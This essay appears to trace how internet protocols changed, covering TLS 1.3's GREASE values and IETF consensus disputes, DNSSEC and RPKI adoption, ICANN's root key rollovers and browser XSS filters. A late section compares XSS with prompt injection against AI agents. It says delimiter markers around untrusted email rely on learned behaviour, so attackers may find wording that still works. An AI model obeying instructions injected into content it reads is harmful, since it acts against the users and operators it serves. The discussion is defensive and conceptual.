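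Without the reserved value, both servers would have chosen 0x0304, and nobody would have noticed the fault until a browser offered TLS 1.4. The reserved value makes the faulty server fail the first time its programmer tests it with that browser, while the code is still easy to change. Making an exception for one number does not help, because the browser might send 0x8A8A next time. A careless programmer could still make an exception for all sixteen reserved version numbers, which follow an obvious pattern from 0x0A0A to 0xFAFA.

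GREASE is aimed at servers. In the November 2017 mailing list thread *PR#1091*, Andrei Popov of Microsoft described the plan for browsers to advertise non-existent versions, and Yuhong Bao objected that this tested only how the browser's first message was handled. GREASE does not help with a middlebox that rejects an unfamiliar reply from the server.

GREASE also fails to detect devices that already use a number for something else. Some Canon printers used a TLS library that had assigned extension number 40 to an experimental feature. When TLS 1.3 used 40 for the browser's key material, the printers' web pages stopped loading in Chrome. The printers could have ignored every GREASE value correctly and still failed. Benjamin suggested changing the number because printer owners rarely install updates, and the published standard uses 51.

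### Fewer options, used more often

*Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms* (Thomson and Pauly, 2021, RFC 9170) generalizes from this experience, arguing that a protocol's ability to change depends on people regularly using its mechanisms for change, however well the specification describes them. One example is the TLS extension that tells a server which website the browser wants. Its designers allowed for several types of name, but only domain names came into use. Implementations became so inconsistent that the IETF gave up on adding another type.

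The TLS 1.3 trials fit this argument. Browsers had kept adding extensions, and most servers tolerated new ones. But the version number had changed only three times since SSL 3.0, and many servers could not handle a fourth change. Although this evidence comes from a single protocol, the mechanism is plausible because programmers test against the traffic they can see.

A protocol should still limit how many choices it offers, even if it uses them regularly. Housley (2015) sets out the limits in *Guidelines for Cryptographic Algorithm Agility and Selecting Mandatory-to-Implement Algorithms* (RFC 7696). A protocol needs to be able to change algorithms, but each extra one adds code that may contain mistakes, and an attacker can try to steer both sides towards a weak one. Somebody must also eventually withdraw the weak algorithm, and browser makers hesitate to be the first to do so.

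FREAK and Logjam, two attacks published in 2015, exploited servers that still accepted deliberately weak keys designed to satisfy US export rules of the 1990s. An attacker on the network could trick a browser and server into using these keys. Benjamin blamed a gap in TLS 1.2, where the server's signature covers two random numbers and its key material but not the earlier negotiation. Kotzias, Razaghpanah and colleagues (2018), in *Coming of Age*, studied changes in TLS use since 2012 and found that clients, especially browsers, adopted new algorithms quickly but dropped old ones slowly. A significant amount of client software still offered unsafe ciphers, probably without its makers realising.

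TLS 1.2 encouraged this accumulation because each entry in its cipher list, called a cipher suite, specifies a full combination of key exchange, signature, cipher and hash. Covering every combination of four key exchange methods, three signature methods and five pairs of cipher and hash would need 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 entries. TLS 1.3 negotiates the three parts separately, so the same options would need only 4 + 3 + 5 = 12 entries. The official registry came to hold more than 300 suites for TLS 1.2 and earlier, while RFC 8446 defined five for TLS 1.3.

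TLS 1.3 also removed the legacy ciphers and an old form of key exchange that some companies relied on to inspect traffic, which led to a separate dispute. Its short list of options protects only connections that use TLS 1.3. A server that still accepts TLS 1.2 has to manage the older options too, and Benjamin saw no hope of removing TLS 1.2 "for a very very long time".

### A gateway that rejects unknown fields

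An agent protocol could fail in the same way, although this is an inference from TLS, not a reported incident. Suppose a company sends all its agents' tool calls through a gateway that checks them against a list of permitted fields. A new version of the calendar specification adds a field recording which email the agent had just read, so that an investigator can trace a suspicious invitation. The agent and the calendar both support the field, but the gateway's two-year-old software rejects calls that contain it, so the agent's maker leaves the field out to keep bookings working.

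*Can I haz TLS 1.3 ?* (Böck, 2017) quotes a message in which Rich Salz described network hardware that would "fail closed" when it did not recognise TLS 1.3. The gateway's owner might have a better reason to block what the gateway does not recognise. An unknown field in a tool call could carry private data out of the company or ask for an action that the company's rules forbid, and the gateway can safely ignore the field only if the calendar ignores it too.

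A specification could therefore define two kinds of field, those that a gateway must understand before it forwards a call and those that it may pass on unread. Agents could include reserved, meaningless fields of the second kind from the first version on, and a conformance test could check that gateways let them through. Because GREASE left replies largely untested, calendars and other tools would need to include such fields in their replies too.

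## Two disputes over consensus in the IETF's TLS working group

Field trials could show the TLS working group which form of TLS 1.3 got through firewalls, but they could not settle who should be able to read encrypted traffic or how far to trust a new kind of cryptography. From 2016 to 2018, banks and data-centre operators fought the group over access to encrypted traffic. An argument over the new cryptography began in 2025 and was still going on at the end of 2026. Joseph Salowey and Sean Turner chaired the group during both disputes.

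### Why banks could no longer decrypt their recordings

Many banks record the traffic inside their data centres and decrypt it later to find out why a payment failed or how an intruder got in. Older versions of TLS made this easy because they allowed RSA key exchange, in which the browser chose a secret, encrypted it with the server's public key and sent it across the network. Anyone with the server's private key could recover that secret from a recording and decrypt the session, so a bank only had to give its monitoring system a copy of the key.

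A thief who stole the key could do the same with years of recordings. Forward secrecy is the property that stealing a long-term key does not expose past sessions. TLS 1.3 provides it by having the two sides agree on a secret using temporary keys, in an exchange called Diffie-Hellman. The browser picks a private number a and sends gᵃ, and the server picks b and sends gᵇ. Each side then raises what it received to the power of its own number:

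(gᵇ)ᵃ = (gᵃ)ᵇ = gᵃᵇ

An eavesdropper sees gᵃ and gᵇ but cannot feasibly compute gᵃᵇ. The server's long-term key now only signs the handshake. Once both sides delete a and b, nobody can decrypt the recording, not even the bank that owns the server.

In September 2016, Andrew Kennedy of BITS, the technology policy division of a US financial industry group, asked the working group to keep RSA key exchange. The cryptographer Kenny Paterson said no and added that the group had dropped it about a dozen drafts earlier.

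The next proposal, *Data Center use of Static Diffie-Hellman in TLS 1.3* (2017) by Matthew Green, Ralph Droms and colleagues, barely changed the specification. It described a server that keeps the same b for a long period and shares it with the monitoring system, which takes gᵃ from the recording and computes (gᵃ)ᵇ. Browsers need no new software, and their users get no obvious sign that a third party can read the session.

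Operators argued that the alternatives were worse because proxies that decrypt and re-encrypt traffic add delay and another point of failure, and a server's own logs are least reliable when the server is failing or an intruder controls it. Opponents, including Stephen Farrell, who later co-wrote the ban on TLS 1.0, replied that nothing would confine static keys to data centres and that a government could demand copies. The IETF had also decided in 2000, in RFC 2804, not to consider wiretapping requirements when writing standards. Companies that needed passive decryption could keep TLS 1.2 on their internal networks or have servers export each session's keys.

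The chairs asked for a hum in Prague in July 2017, and the room was divided. Droms and Russ Housley, a former IETF chair, then proposed *TLS 1.3 Option for Negotiation of Visibility in the Datacenter*. The server would attach a copy of the session's secrets, encrypted for the monitoring system, but only if the client had requested it in its first message. This answered the complaint that users would not know. Opponents pointed out that a network or a government could refuse connections from any client that did not make the request. In London in March 2018, the chairs again found no consensus to take up the work, and the group dropped it.

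Reaching that result took 18 months. The opponents never had to show that they were the majority, because new work needs rough consensus and a divided working group was enough to stop it. Neither Housley's standing in the IETF nor the size of the banks changed that. The redesign answered some of the objections, but the remaining one was about whom TLS should serve, which a different message format could not settle.

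### ETSI's variant and NIST's guide

The proponents took their proposal for static keys to a separate standards body, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). In October 2018, two months after the IETF published TLS 1.3, ETSI published a variant called eTLS. An eTLS server reuses its Diffie-Hellman key, as Green and Droms had proposed, and its certificate can include a field disclosing that others may have access to the traffic. An ordinary TLS 1.3 browser can connect to such a server without checking that field.

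The IETF had no power to withdraw ETSI's specification, but it objected to the name eTLS because readers could mistake the protocol for a version of TLS. ETSI renamed it Enterprise Transport Security in 2019. That year the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told people not to use it. The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities also lists the protocol, as CVE-2019-9191, because it lacks forward secrecy for each session.

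The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) eventually gave operators practical instructions in *Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3 within the Enterprise*, finished in 2025. It demonstrates three methods for reading a company's internal traffic. Servers can reuse a Diffie-Hellman key for a limited time or send each session's keys to the monitoring system, or a proxy can decrypt the traffic as it passes. The second method still uses fresh keys for each session, but the store of exported keys becomes a target for attackers. Anyone designing records of agent activity will have to protect a similar store.

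The working group has since moved further from the banks' position. Salowey (2026), in *WG Last Call*, reported that the group had agreed to turn TLS 1.3's advice against reusing a key between connections into a ban. According to a 2026 message on the group's mailing list, nobody objected. A server that reuses its key, as ETSI's variant requires, breaks that rule. Reusing keys may still be reasonable inside one company, but the company can no longer call it standard TLS 1.3.

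### One kind of cryptography or two

A large enough quantum computer could calculate the private numbers in a Diffie-Hellman exchange from the values sent across the network. No such machine exists yet, but an attacker can record traffic now and decrypt it once one does. In August 2024, NIST standardised ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret and should resist quantum attacks. Its security depends on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

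*ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* (Connolly, 2026) specifies how to use ML-KEM alone. The client generates a temporary key pair and sends the public key. The server uses that key to produce a secret and a ciphertext, and the client recovers the same secret from the ciphertext. TLS 1.3 then uses this secret in place of the Diffie-Hellman secret gᵃᵇ. In the middle of ML-KEM's three sizes, the public key is 1,184 bytes and the ciphertext is 1,088 bytes.

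A hybrid runs both ML-KEM and an elliptic-curve Diffie-Hellman exchange, then derives the session's keys from both secrets. An attacker has to break both to read a recorded session. The most prominent hybrid, X25519MLKEM768, combines ML-KEM with the X25519 curve. Lee (2026) wrote that the hybrid adds 32 bytes and less than a millisecond of computing, in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, an appeal to readers of a cryptography mailing list to oppose Connolly's draft.

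Supporters of hybrids had a recent example of a post-quantum algorithm failing. In 2019, Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE, a candidate in NIST's post-quantum competition, in combination with X25519. In 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE on an ordinary computer. The recorded test connections stayed private because X25519 remained secure.

Daniel J. Bernstein, who designed X25519, became the most persistent opponent of the standalone draft. In his reply to the 2026 last call, he described software bugs as the main risk and the elliptic-curve layer as the protection against them. A programmer's mistake can expose the ML-KEM secret even if the mathematics is sound.

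Most supporters of the standalone draft gave practical reasons for it and did not argue that it was safer. Some buyers, including US national security agencies, follow rules built around ML-KEM alone, and one method takes less code to write and maintain than two. If quantum computers arrive, the elliptic-curve half will stop adding protection and somebody will have to remove it. The official registry already listed number codes for standalone ML-KEM, and some products used them. Dukhovni (2026) argued on the cryptography list that people who chose this option needed a stable description of how to use it, and that publishing one did not mean endorsing the option.

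The two sides agreed on more than their messages suggest. Connolly accepts in the security section that a hybrid remains secure as long as either component is unbroken, and nobody offered a known attack on ML-KEM. They disagreed over whether the IETF should document a choice that most of them would not recommend, given that some buyers will take any RFC as approval.

### Why participants suspect hidden influence

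Part of the distrust goes back to Dual EC, a random number generator that NIST standardised in 2006. It used two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. From its internal state s, it calculated the point sQ and output most of that point's x-coordinate. It took its next state from sP. If whoever chose the points knew a number d such that P = dQ, they could reconstruct sQ from the output, trying about 65,000 possibilities for the missing bits, and multiply:

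d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

They would then know the next state and could predict everything that followed, including keys. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson pointed out this possibility in 2007. In 2013, newspapers citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had worked to weaken the standard. NIST dropped the generator in 2014.

An NSA employee co-wrote a 2008 TLS proposal called Extended Random, which would have made each side reveal more random data and so made Dual EC easier to exploit. The IETF never adopted it, but the Canon printers that TLS 1.3 broke included it as an experimental feature under extension number 40.

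This explains why participants noticed who was writing to them, though none of it is evidence against ML-KEM, which came out of an open international competition. The thread of replies to the 2026 last call includes a message from an NSA address. In *WG Adoption Call for ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3*, Nico Williams supported the chairs' decision to adopt the draft and hoped that standalone ML-KEM, unlike Dual EC, would stay within the organisations that required it.

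Dual EC also led to a change in Connolly's draft. During the exchange, the server generates random data that the client recovers exactly. Jacob Appelbaum observed that a server with a bad random number generator would therefore send the generator's raw output to any client that connected. The draft now includes a warning to implementers about this and a citation to a 2014 analysis of Dual EC in TLS software.

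### Four calls for consensus

The chairs put the standalone draft to the group four times. The tally of the second Last Call comes from Lee, who opposed the draft. *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* (2026), by the security consultant Marin Ivezic, is the only detailed account of the July 2026 decision.

| Call | Question | Reported numbers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Adopt the draft? | 23 for, 6 against, 1 ambivalent | Consensus to adopt |
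| November 2025 | Publish version 05? | Not given | No consensus to publish as it stood |
| February 2026 | Publish version 07? | 21 for, 22 against, according to Lee | Not sent for publication |
| June–July 2026 | Publish any standalone specification? | "Roughly 7/10" for, among established participants and experts, according to Ivezic | Rough consensus to publish |

After the chairs announced adoption in April 2025, Bernstein took the first step in an appeal by asking them to explain on the public list how they had judged consensus. One person replied that the consensus was "very obvious" and warned that Bernstein would eventually be stopped from "playing these games". In June 2025 Paul Wouters, the responsible area director, declined on procedural grounds to consider the substance of the complaint. Bernstein took it to the IESG in August.

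The IESG told Wouters to evaluate the call properly, and in November 2025 he published the arguments on each side, with the names of everyone who took part. He rejected the claim that leaving out the older method was a basic flaw, because ML-KEM had no known flaws and TLS still allowed elliptic curves on their own. This answered only part of the objection, since a hybrid is meant to protect against flaws nobody has found yet. Wouters concluded that the remaining objections rested on personal opinions about risk and trust, and upheld the adoption.

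Bernstein received a reasoned reply to his appeal seven months after he asked for one, but the result did not change. In a later appeal he alleged NSA influence, false claims of consensus and conflicts of interest among the area directors. The Internet Architecture Board answered one appeal in January 2026 and denied another on 30 June.

By then the opposition had grown well beyond Bernstein. During the February call, Kobeissi (2026), a cryptographer who had studied the design, asked the chairs to record a "blocking objection". David Adrian replied that rough consensus "is not veto-based". He was right, but the chairs still had to answer the objection.

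Before the third last call, the group gave the opponents several things they wanted. It marked X25519MLKEM768 as recommended in the registry and left the standalone versions unmarked. It also banned key reuse. Kobeissi updated a formal model of TLS 1.3, and Salowey cited the updated model as support for the security of both designs. Salowey also cited statements from three other standards bodies that wanted an RFC to refer to, including 3GPP, which writes mobile phone standards. He asked participants to state whether they supported publication, without further discussion, because they had been through most of the arguments several times. Without rough consensus, the group would stop work on the draft.

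Both sides tried to recruit supporters. In a reply to Lee, one participant insisted that this was not a vote and that the chairs could ignore dozens of people who had joined in July merely to oppose the draft. The same participant defended the moderation of Bernstein's messages, which Lee had complained about, on the grounds that Bernstein had refused to follow the list's rules. Another participant thought that the IETF did vote, whatever it called the practice, and that both sides had tried to inflate their numbers.

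On 19 July 2026, Salowey declared rough consensus. Ivezic reports that Salowey said he was not relying on raw counts, but gave a figure of roughly seven in ten among earlier participants and people with demonstrated expertise. Fabiana Da Pieve, who leads the European Commission's post-quantum cryptography team, asked how the chairs had counted and weighed the responses. Salowey answered that the messages were public and that the chairs would release no further analysis.

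Ivezic thinks the decision was defensible but the way the chairs counted was not, and that seems right. Filtering out newcomers is a sensible defence against a recruitment campaign, and it could have worked equally against either side. But once the chairs gave a proportion, outsiders needed to know whom they had counted. Explaining why each main objection had failed would have been more useful than giving a proportion, and closer to the IETF's own rule.

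The working group did address several narrower objections. Appelbaum got the warning he had asked for, and Muhammad Usama Sardar, who had pressed for formal analysis, said that the revised draft resolved his technical concerns. But the cryptographer Tanja Lange wrote in July that the group had addressed none of her concerns.

### The position at the end of 2026

Salowey sent the draft to the IESG on 28 July (*Publication has been requested for draft-ietf-tls-mlkem-09*, 2026). The IESG's *Last Call* to the whole IETF ran until 13 August. By early November, 19 months after the adoption call, the IESG had approved the draft, and it was waiting for an editor to prepare it as an RFC. It will be an informational document outside the standards track, and its registry entries will be marked N, which means the IETF makes no statement about whether the method is suitable.

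The hybrid moved through the standards process more easily. The IESG approved it as a Proposed Standard in February 2026, and *Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3* (Kwiatkowski, Kampanakis and colleagues, 2026) was published in August as RFC 10024. Chrome had enabled X25519MLKEM768 by default in 2024, so its users had the protection well before the standard was published.

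On 2 December 2026, the NSA urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, citing recent advances in mathematical research. It did not name the systems affected. The NSA and two other US agencies said in a statement that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

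Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the algorithms the advisory mentioned that 256-bit elliptic curves, including X25519, are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought, and that ML-KEM is sound. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance had already favoured the same larger keys. If Valsorda is right, the elliptic-curve half of the recommended hybrid adds little protection against anyone who has the new attack, though the hybrid would still be no easier to break than ML-KEM alone. The episode also supports Bernstein's side, because confidence in a well-studied method can apparently fall in a day, and cryptographers have studied ML-KEM for less time.

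The opponents of standalone ML-KEM had no reason to take their work to another body, as the banks had done, because the hybrid they wanted was already a standard. They could appeal again or try to persuade implementers. A server can choose standalone ML-KEM only if the client offers it, so browser makers can prevent its use in their browsers by not offering it.

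## DNSSEC and RPKI as security upgrades that no one could order

Browser makers could retire old TLS versions because they controlled the program at one end of most web connections. No company has that position in the domain name system (DNS), which turns names such as example.com into numeric addresses, or in the routing system, which carries traffic between networks. The IETF wrote a security upgrade for each system but could not make anyone use it. Millions of domain owners and the operators of tens of thousands of networks decide for themselves whether to adopt the upgrades.

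### What the signatures prove

DNSSEC (Domain Name System Security Extensions) lets a domain's owner sign its DNS records. A laptop normally sends its DNS queries to a resolver, a server that looks up the answers and is often run by an internet provider. Without signatures, a resolver that accepts a forged answer can send a bank's customers to an attacker's machine. With DNSSEC, the resolver uses the bank's public key to check the answer's signature. The operator of .com signs a fingerprint of that key, and the operator of the DNS root zone does the same for .com's key. If a signature is wrong, the resolver returns an error instead of an address.

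RPKI (Resource Public Key Infrastructure) lets networks prove which addresses they may announce. Networks tell their neighbours which blocks of addresses they can reach, and the neighbours pass these announcements on. In February 2008, Pakistan Telecom announced some of YouTube's addresses to block the site in Pakistan, and drew YouTube traffic from much of the world. Under RPKI, the holder of a block publishes a signed statement naming the network that may announce it. Other networks can then classify an announcement as valid, invalid or not covered, and drop the invalid ones. This catches most accidents, but an attacker can still pass the check by forging a path that ends in the authorised network's number.

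Each upgrade needs two groups to act. Holders of names or addresses have to sign, and operators of resolvers or networks have to check.

| | DNSSEC | RPKI |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness publicly known | 1995 | 1997 |
| Core specification | March 2005 | February 2012 |
| Signing in 2024 | About 4% of .com names, about 60% of .nl names | Half of IPv4 routes |
| Checking in 2024 | Resolvers serving about a third of users | Invalid routes spread half to two-thirds less widely |

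The signing figures for DNSSEC come from the registries that run .com and .nl. APNIC, the address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, measures how widely DNSSEC signatures are checked by running tests inside online advertisements. For RPKI, NIST counts signed routes, and Doug Madory of the monitoring company Kentik studied how far invalid routes spread.

Rates of DNSSEC checking vary widely around the worldwide average. CircleID's *DNSSEC Validation Climbs Across Africa Ahead of Root Key Rollover* reports rates of 53% for Africa, about 60% for Nigeria and nearly 98% for Ghana, citing the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which coordinates the root of the DNS. A country's rate can rise quickly if a few large providers switch checking on, whereas signing depends on the owner of each name.

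### Why the first adopter loses money

Suppose a bank is deciding whether to sign its domain. All the figures here are invented. Forged DNS answers would cost it 10,000 a year on average (L), but signing prevents only the part of that loss that falls on customers whose resolvers check (v). Running the system costs 5,000 a year (C). There is also a 1% chance each year (p) that a mistake with the keys takes the bank offline, at a cost of 200,000 (D). Signing pays if:

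v × L > C + p × D

With a third of its customers protected, the bank saves about 3,300 and spends 7,000. It breaks even only when the resolvers of 70% of its customers check DNSSEC signatures. If every resolver checked, the bank would gain 3,000 a year, but it cannot make them check by signing first.

Similarly, an internet provider that checks DNSSEC signatures prevents little fraud while few domains have them. When a popular site makes a mistake with its keys, the provider's customers blame the provider, because they can't open the site while customers of a competitor that doesn't check signatures can. The same problem will arise with shared records of agent activity, because a company's log is more useful to an investigator when other companies keep matching ones.

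Adopting DNSSEC can cause an outage. In September 2021, the messaging company Slack signed its main domain, ran into a fault and withdrew the signing information. Resolvers that had stored the old information kept expecting signatures, so some users could not connect for up to a day.

### What changed for RPKI

RPKI had the same problem at first, because a signed statement achieved nothing until other networks dropped the routes that contradicted it. The largest networks then began to do so. AT&T started dropping invalid routes from its peers in February 2019, and NTT and Telia, which carry traffic for many smaller networks, followed in 2020. When a network like that drops a false route, it also keeps the route from spreading to networks that do no checking, so a few decisions raised v for everyone who had signed.

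They also moved the blame for mistakes onto the companies that made them. A network that is alone in dropping a wrongly signed route gets complaints from its own customers, but when ten large networks drop it, the company that made the mistake becomes unreachable from much of the internet and has a strong reason to fix it.

Signing also became easier. The regional address registries offered to hold the keys, and a network could create its statement by filling in a web form. In the bank's calculation, lowering C to 500 and raising v to 60% gives a benefit of 6,000 for a cost of 2,500. DNSSEC has often required more coordination, because the company that hosts a domain's DNS may have to send a key fingerprint to the registry through a separate registrar.

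Public scores added pressure. Cloudflare launched a page in April 2020 where people could test whether their provider dropped invalid routes, and the Internet Society's MANRS programme published measurements of routing security. The Dutch government committed in 2023 to using RPKI on all its networks by the end of 2024. The White House published a routing security roadmap in September 2024, four months after NIST's monitor showed half of IPv4 routes signed. Government pressure may explain some later adoption, particularly in the United States, but it came too late to have started the growth. The other changes happened close together, so their separate effects are hard to measure.

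The IETF community had described much of this problem in 2008 in *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (RFC 5218), which Dave Thaler and Bernard Aboba wrote for the Internet Architecture Board. It argues that a protocol does best when it meets a real need, when people can adopt it one at a time, and when the organisations that bear the cost also benefit. Good technical design helps, but protocols have succeeded without it.

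DNSSEC's slow start fits that account well. The Dutch registry offered registrars a discount for signed names, and .nl reached a far higher share of signed names than .com under the same specification. RPKI is a harder case because its adoption sped up while its basic design stayed the same, so the protocol's properties alone cannot explain the change. RFC 5218 lists lower costs and outside incentives as ways to overcome a poor start, but it gives less attention to how much a few large operators can change the benefit for everyone else.

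### The case for not signing

Many operators may also have passed over DNSSEC because they reasonably judged that it was not worth the trouble. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek made this case in *Against DNSSEC* (2015). TLS already protects people who reach the wrong machine, because an attacker who forges a DNS answer still lacks a certificate for the real site's name. Ptacek also objected that DNSSEC encrypts nothing and gives the governments and companies that run top-level domains more control over trust.

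If TLS stops nine out of ten of these attacks, L in the bank's calculation falls from 10,000 to 1,000. The bank would then lose money by signing even if every resolver checked signatures. On this view, there is no coordination problem to solve, and more persuasion or better tools would only lead people to waste money.

CircleID's *DNSSEC Doesn't Need a Better Story* attributes the difficulty to operational problems instead, including key changes, coordination with registrars and missing automation. The two explanations are compatible, because an owner who expected a large benefit would put up with some inconvenience. A small discount would not have had such a large effect in the Netherlands if either the burden or the benefit had seemed large.

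The weak point in Ptacek's argument is how certificates are issued. A certificate company usually confirms that an applicant controls a domain by looking something up in the DNS or connecting to the address it finds there. An attacker who can forge the DNS answer may obtain a genuine certificate, and TLS then offers no protection. Since March 2026, industry rules have required certificate companies to check DNSSEC signatures where a domain has them, so an owner gets some benefit from signing even if none of its customers' resolvers check. This makes the case for signing considerably stronger for banks and email providers than it was in 2015, though Ptacek's judgement may still be right for a small website.

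### The root key change that ICANN postponed

One part of DNSSEC does change on a single organisation's timetable, because ICANN decides when to replace the root's public key. Every resolver that checks signatures keeps a copy or fingerprint of that key, and a resolver that doesn't get the new one eventually rejects genuine answers along with forged ones.

Since 2007, an IETF standard called RFC 5011 has provided an automatic way to distribute a new key. ICANN publishes the new key in the root zone, signed with the old one. A resolver that sees it there continuously for 30 days begins to trust it. The wait prevents someone who has stolen the old key from immediately installing a key of their own.

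The root had used the same key since 2010, and ICANN planned to replace it on 11 October 2017. Nobody had tried the automatic method on the root before, and until shortly before that date nobody could see whether it was working. In late 2015, an engineer at Verisign, which maintains the root's data, had started drafting a way for resolvers to report which keys they trusted. The IETF published it as RFC 8145 in April 2017.

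ICANN put the new key in the root on 11 July. Thirty days later, most reporting resolvers accepted it, but 6 to 8% still had only the old one, according to CircleID's *A Closer Look at Postponing of Root Zone KSK Rollover Decision* (2017). That share did not shrink in the following weeks. The sample was small, about 1,300 addresses a day at two of the root servers, and the reports did not show how many people relied on each resolver. On 27 September, ICANN postponed the change, two weeks before it was due. There was no known threat to the old key, so waiting carried little risk, and the operational plan already allowed for a delay.

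The figures then got worse. *Roll, Roll, Roll your Root* (Müller, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) describes how researchers found out why. ICANN's data from early 2018 contained 1.2 million addresses, of which more than 500,000 signalled the old key. Over 300,000 of those had sent only one signal. The researchers checked the addresses against all the queries they had sent to one root server, and found that many had also looked up the domains of the same VPN provider. The provider's Android app contained the old key but not the new one. The provider released updates after the researchers contacted it in April, and the share of old-key reports fell sharply.

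One company's app had distorted the main measure of whether the internet was ready for the change. By mid-2018 the share of resolvers that appeared unready was back to about 8%, roughly where it had stood when ICANN postponed the change. ICANN went ahead anyway because it now had reason to think that few users depended on those resolvers.

### What happened in 2018

ICANN changed the key on 11 October 2018. Resolvers could keep the old signed list of keys for up to 48 hours, so failures would appear gradually. One large European provider fetched the old list just before the change, which gave it nearly two days to see how the change affected others.

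ICANN's *The Recent KSK Rollover Summary and Next Steps* (2018) reported that only a handful of resolvers had problems and that two internet providers had outages that might be connected. Müller and colleagues found somewhat more trouble among the 35,719 resolvers they observed through volunteers' measuring devices. Of these, 970 had been checking correctly but began to reject valid answers at some point after the change, and another 747 stopped checking. Not all of these faults involved the key, but 359 resolvers showed clear signs of key trouble, and 218 of those recovered within an hour. The researchers also found strong evidence that the change caused an outage at the Irish provider EIR.

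The postponement ended well for users, though nobody can say how much harm a change in 2017 would have done. But the planners had not foreseen a surge in requests to the root servers for the root's keys. Two of the servers normally received about 15 million of these requests a day. That rose to 75 million after the change and passed a billion in March 2019, after ICANN had marked the old key as revoked. The cause was probably two bugs in BIND, a widely used DNS program, that made resolvers with outdated keys ask repeatedly. One source of the requests was a class exercise that a university had left running. The number of requests fell sharply when ICANN removed the old key.

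### The second change, in October 2026

ICANN had meant to change the key every three years after that, but the pandemic disrupted the ceremonies at which staff use the key. ICANN then had to discard a key made in 2023 because the hardware protecting it was near the end of its supported life, as Wessels and Arends (2026) explain in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*. ICANN made a replacement in 2024 and published it in the root in January 2025, 21 months before the planned change.

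By July 2026, over 95% of reporting resolvers trusted the new key. A second method has a user's device ask its own resolver which keys it trusts. Using this method, Huston (2026) found in *Rolling the Root Key* that fewer than 20% of users behind checking resolvers appeared to have the new key in April, a result he considered improbable. Many resolvers do not support the test, and it relies on an error message that prompts devices to try another resolver, which can hide the answer. When he added one more question to the test, the share fell from 17% to 12%.

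ICANN made the change on 11 October 2026 as planned. Four days later it said that the change was complete and that it was assessing reports of affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS. The higher estimate of readiness was evidently much more accurate.

Most of the failures came from old copies of the key inside other products. *ASUS missed the key* (Niiranen, 2026) describes a test of a one-year-old ASUS router whose latest firmware, released that August, trusted only the old key. Reddit's main site opened, but its images did not load because the router could no longer verify the other domains that served them. A volunteer-made version of the firmware had included the new key since February. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* mentions an administrator who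 reported undelivered email on servers running Ubuntu 22.04 or older.

ICANN could set the date of the key change, but it had no way to update an ASUS router. IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, the official page for the keys, leaves vendors to decide how and when to distribute them. Before the change, Cloudflare's *The keys to the Internet change on October 11, 2026* (2026) explained how users could test their own resolvers, but people who have never heard of DNSSEC are unlikely to do so.

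*Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions* (RFC 8170, 2017), the Internet Architecture Board's advice on such changes, recommends that a plan explain the incentives, set out phases with criteria for moving between them, measure progress, prepare for failure and tell the people affected. ICANN's plan did most of this, and the delay in 2017 shows why preparing for failure matters. The plan's weakest part was measurement, because ICANN could count resolvers but not the people using them. Engineers also learned things from the first change that they could not have learned by planning, including the BIND problem.

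RFC 8170's advice on planning protocol transitions is less useful for the overall spread of DNSSEC and RPKI. Nobody had the authority to move millions of domain owners from one phase of DNSSEC adoption to the next. RPKI grew without a common timetable once large networks had their own reasons to adopt it.

ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027. When it took this step in 2019, requests to the root servers surged afterward. The next replacement will also change the signature algorithm, from RSA to the elliptic-curve method ECDSA. Domain Brief reports that ICANN intends to create the new key in 2027 and retire the RSA key in 2029.

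## How the web handled script injection with detectors and declared policies

Web browsers have a problem much like that of the agent reading the supplier's email. A page usually mixes code from the site's own programmers with text from strangers, such as comments and search terms, and the browser receives it all in one stream. In cross-site scripting (XSS), a stranger's text contains code, and the browser runs it as if the site's programmers had written it.

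Suppose the calendar company lets guests attach a note to a meeting, and its server copies the note into the page:

`<p>Note from guest: See you on Thursday</p>`

If a guest writes a script instead, between the tags `<script>` and `</script>`, and the server copies it unchanged, it will run in the browser of anyone who opens the meeting. The script has the site's full authority, so it can read the rest of the calendar and send requests as the signed-in user. In a variant called reflected XSS, the attacker puts the script in a link, and the server repeats that part of the link in the page it sends back, as a search page repeats the search term. The server doesn't store the script.

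### Where the likeness to prompt injection ends

Prompt injection exploits the same mixing of trusted and untrusted text. Unlike a prompt, however, HTML, the language of web pages, has a formal grammar, in which a tag begins with the character `<`. If the server replaces each `<` in the note with the code `&lt;`, browsers display the character instead of starting a tag, whatever else the guest has written. XSS persists because a large site inserts outside text in thousands of places, the replacement rules differ between them, and programmers miss some.

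Language models have no equivalent of escaping a character as `&lt;`. An agent's maker can put markers around an email and train the model to treat everything between them as information, but the model learns this behaviour from examples and no rule guarantees it, so an attacker may find wording that still works. XSS is therefore an easier problem than prompt injection, and its history is most useful for showing what went wrong even with a clear line between code and data.

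### Filters in Internet Explorer and Chrome

Microsoft built a detector for reflected XSS into Internet Explorer 8. According to Microsoft's *IE 8 XSS Filter Architecture Implementation* (2008), the filter checked each outgoing request for text that looked like script. If it found any, it generated a signature and searched the server's reply for a match. A match meant that the server had probably repeated the attacker's text, so the filter altered that piece of script to stop it running and left the rest of the page alone. In its launch post, quoted in Helme's *Edge to remove XSS Auditor*, Microsoft said that the filter "is not, and will never be, an XSS panacea".

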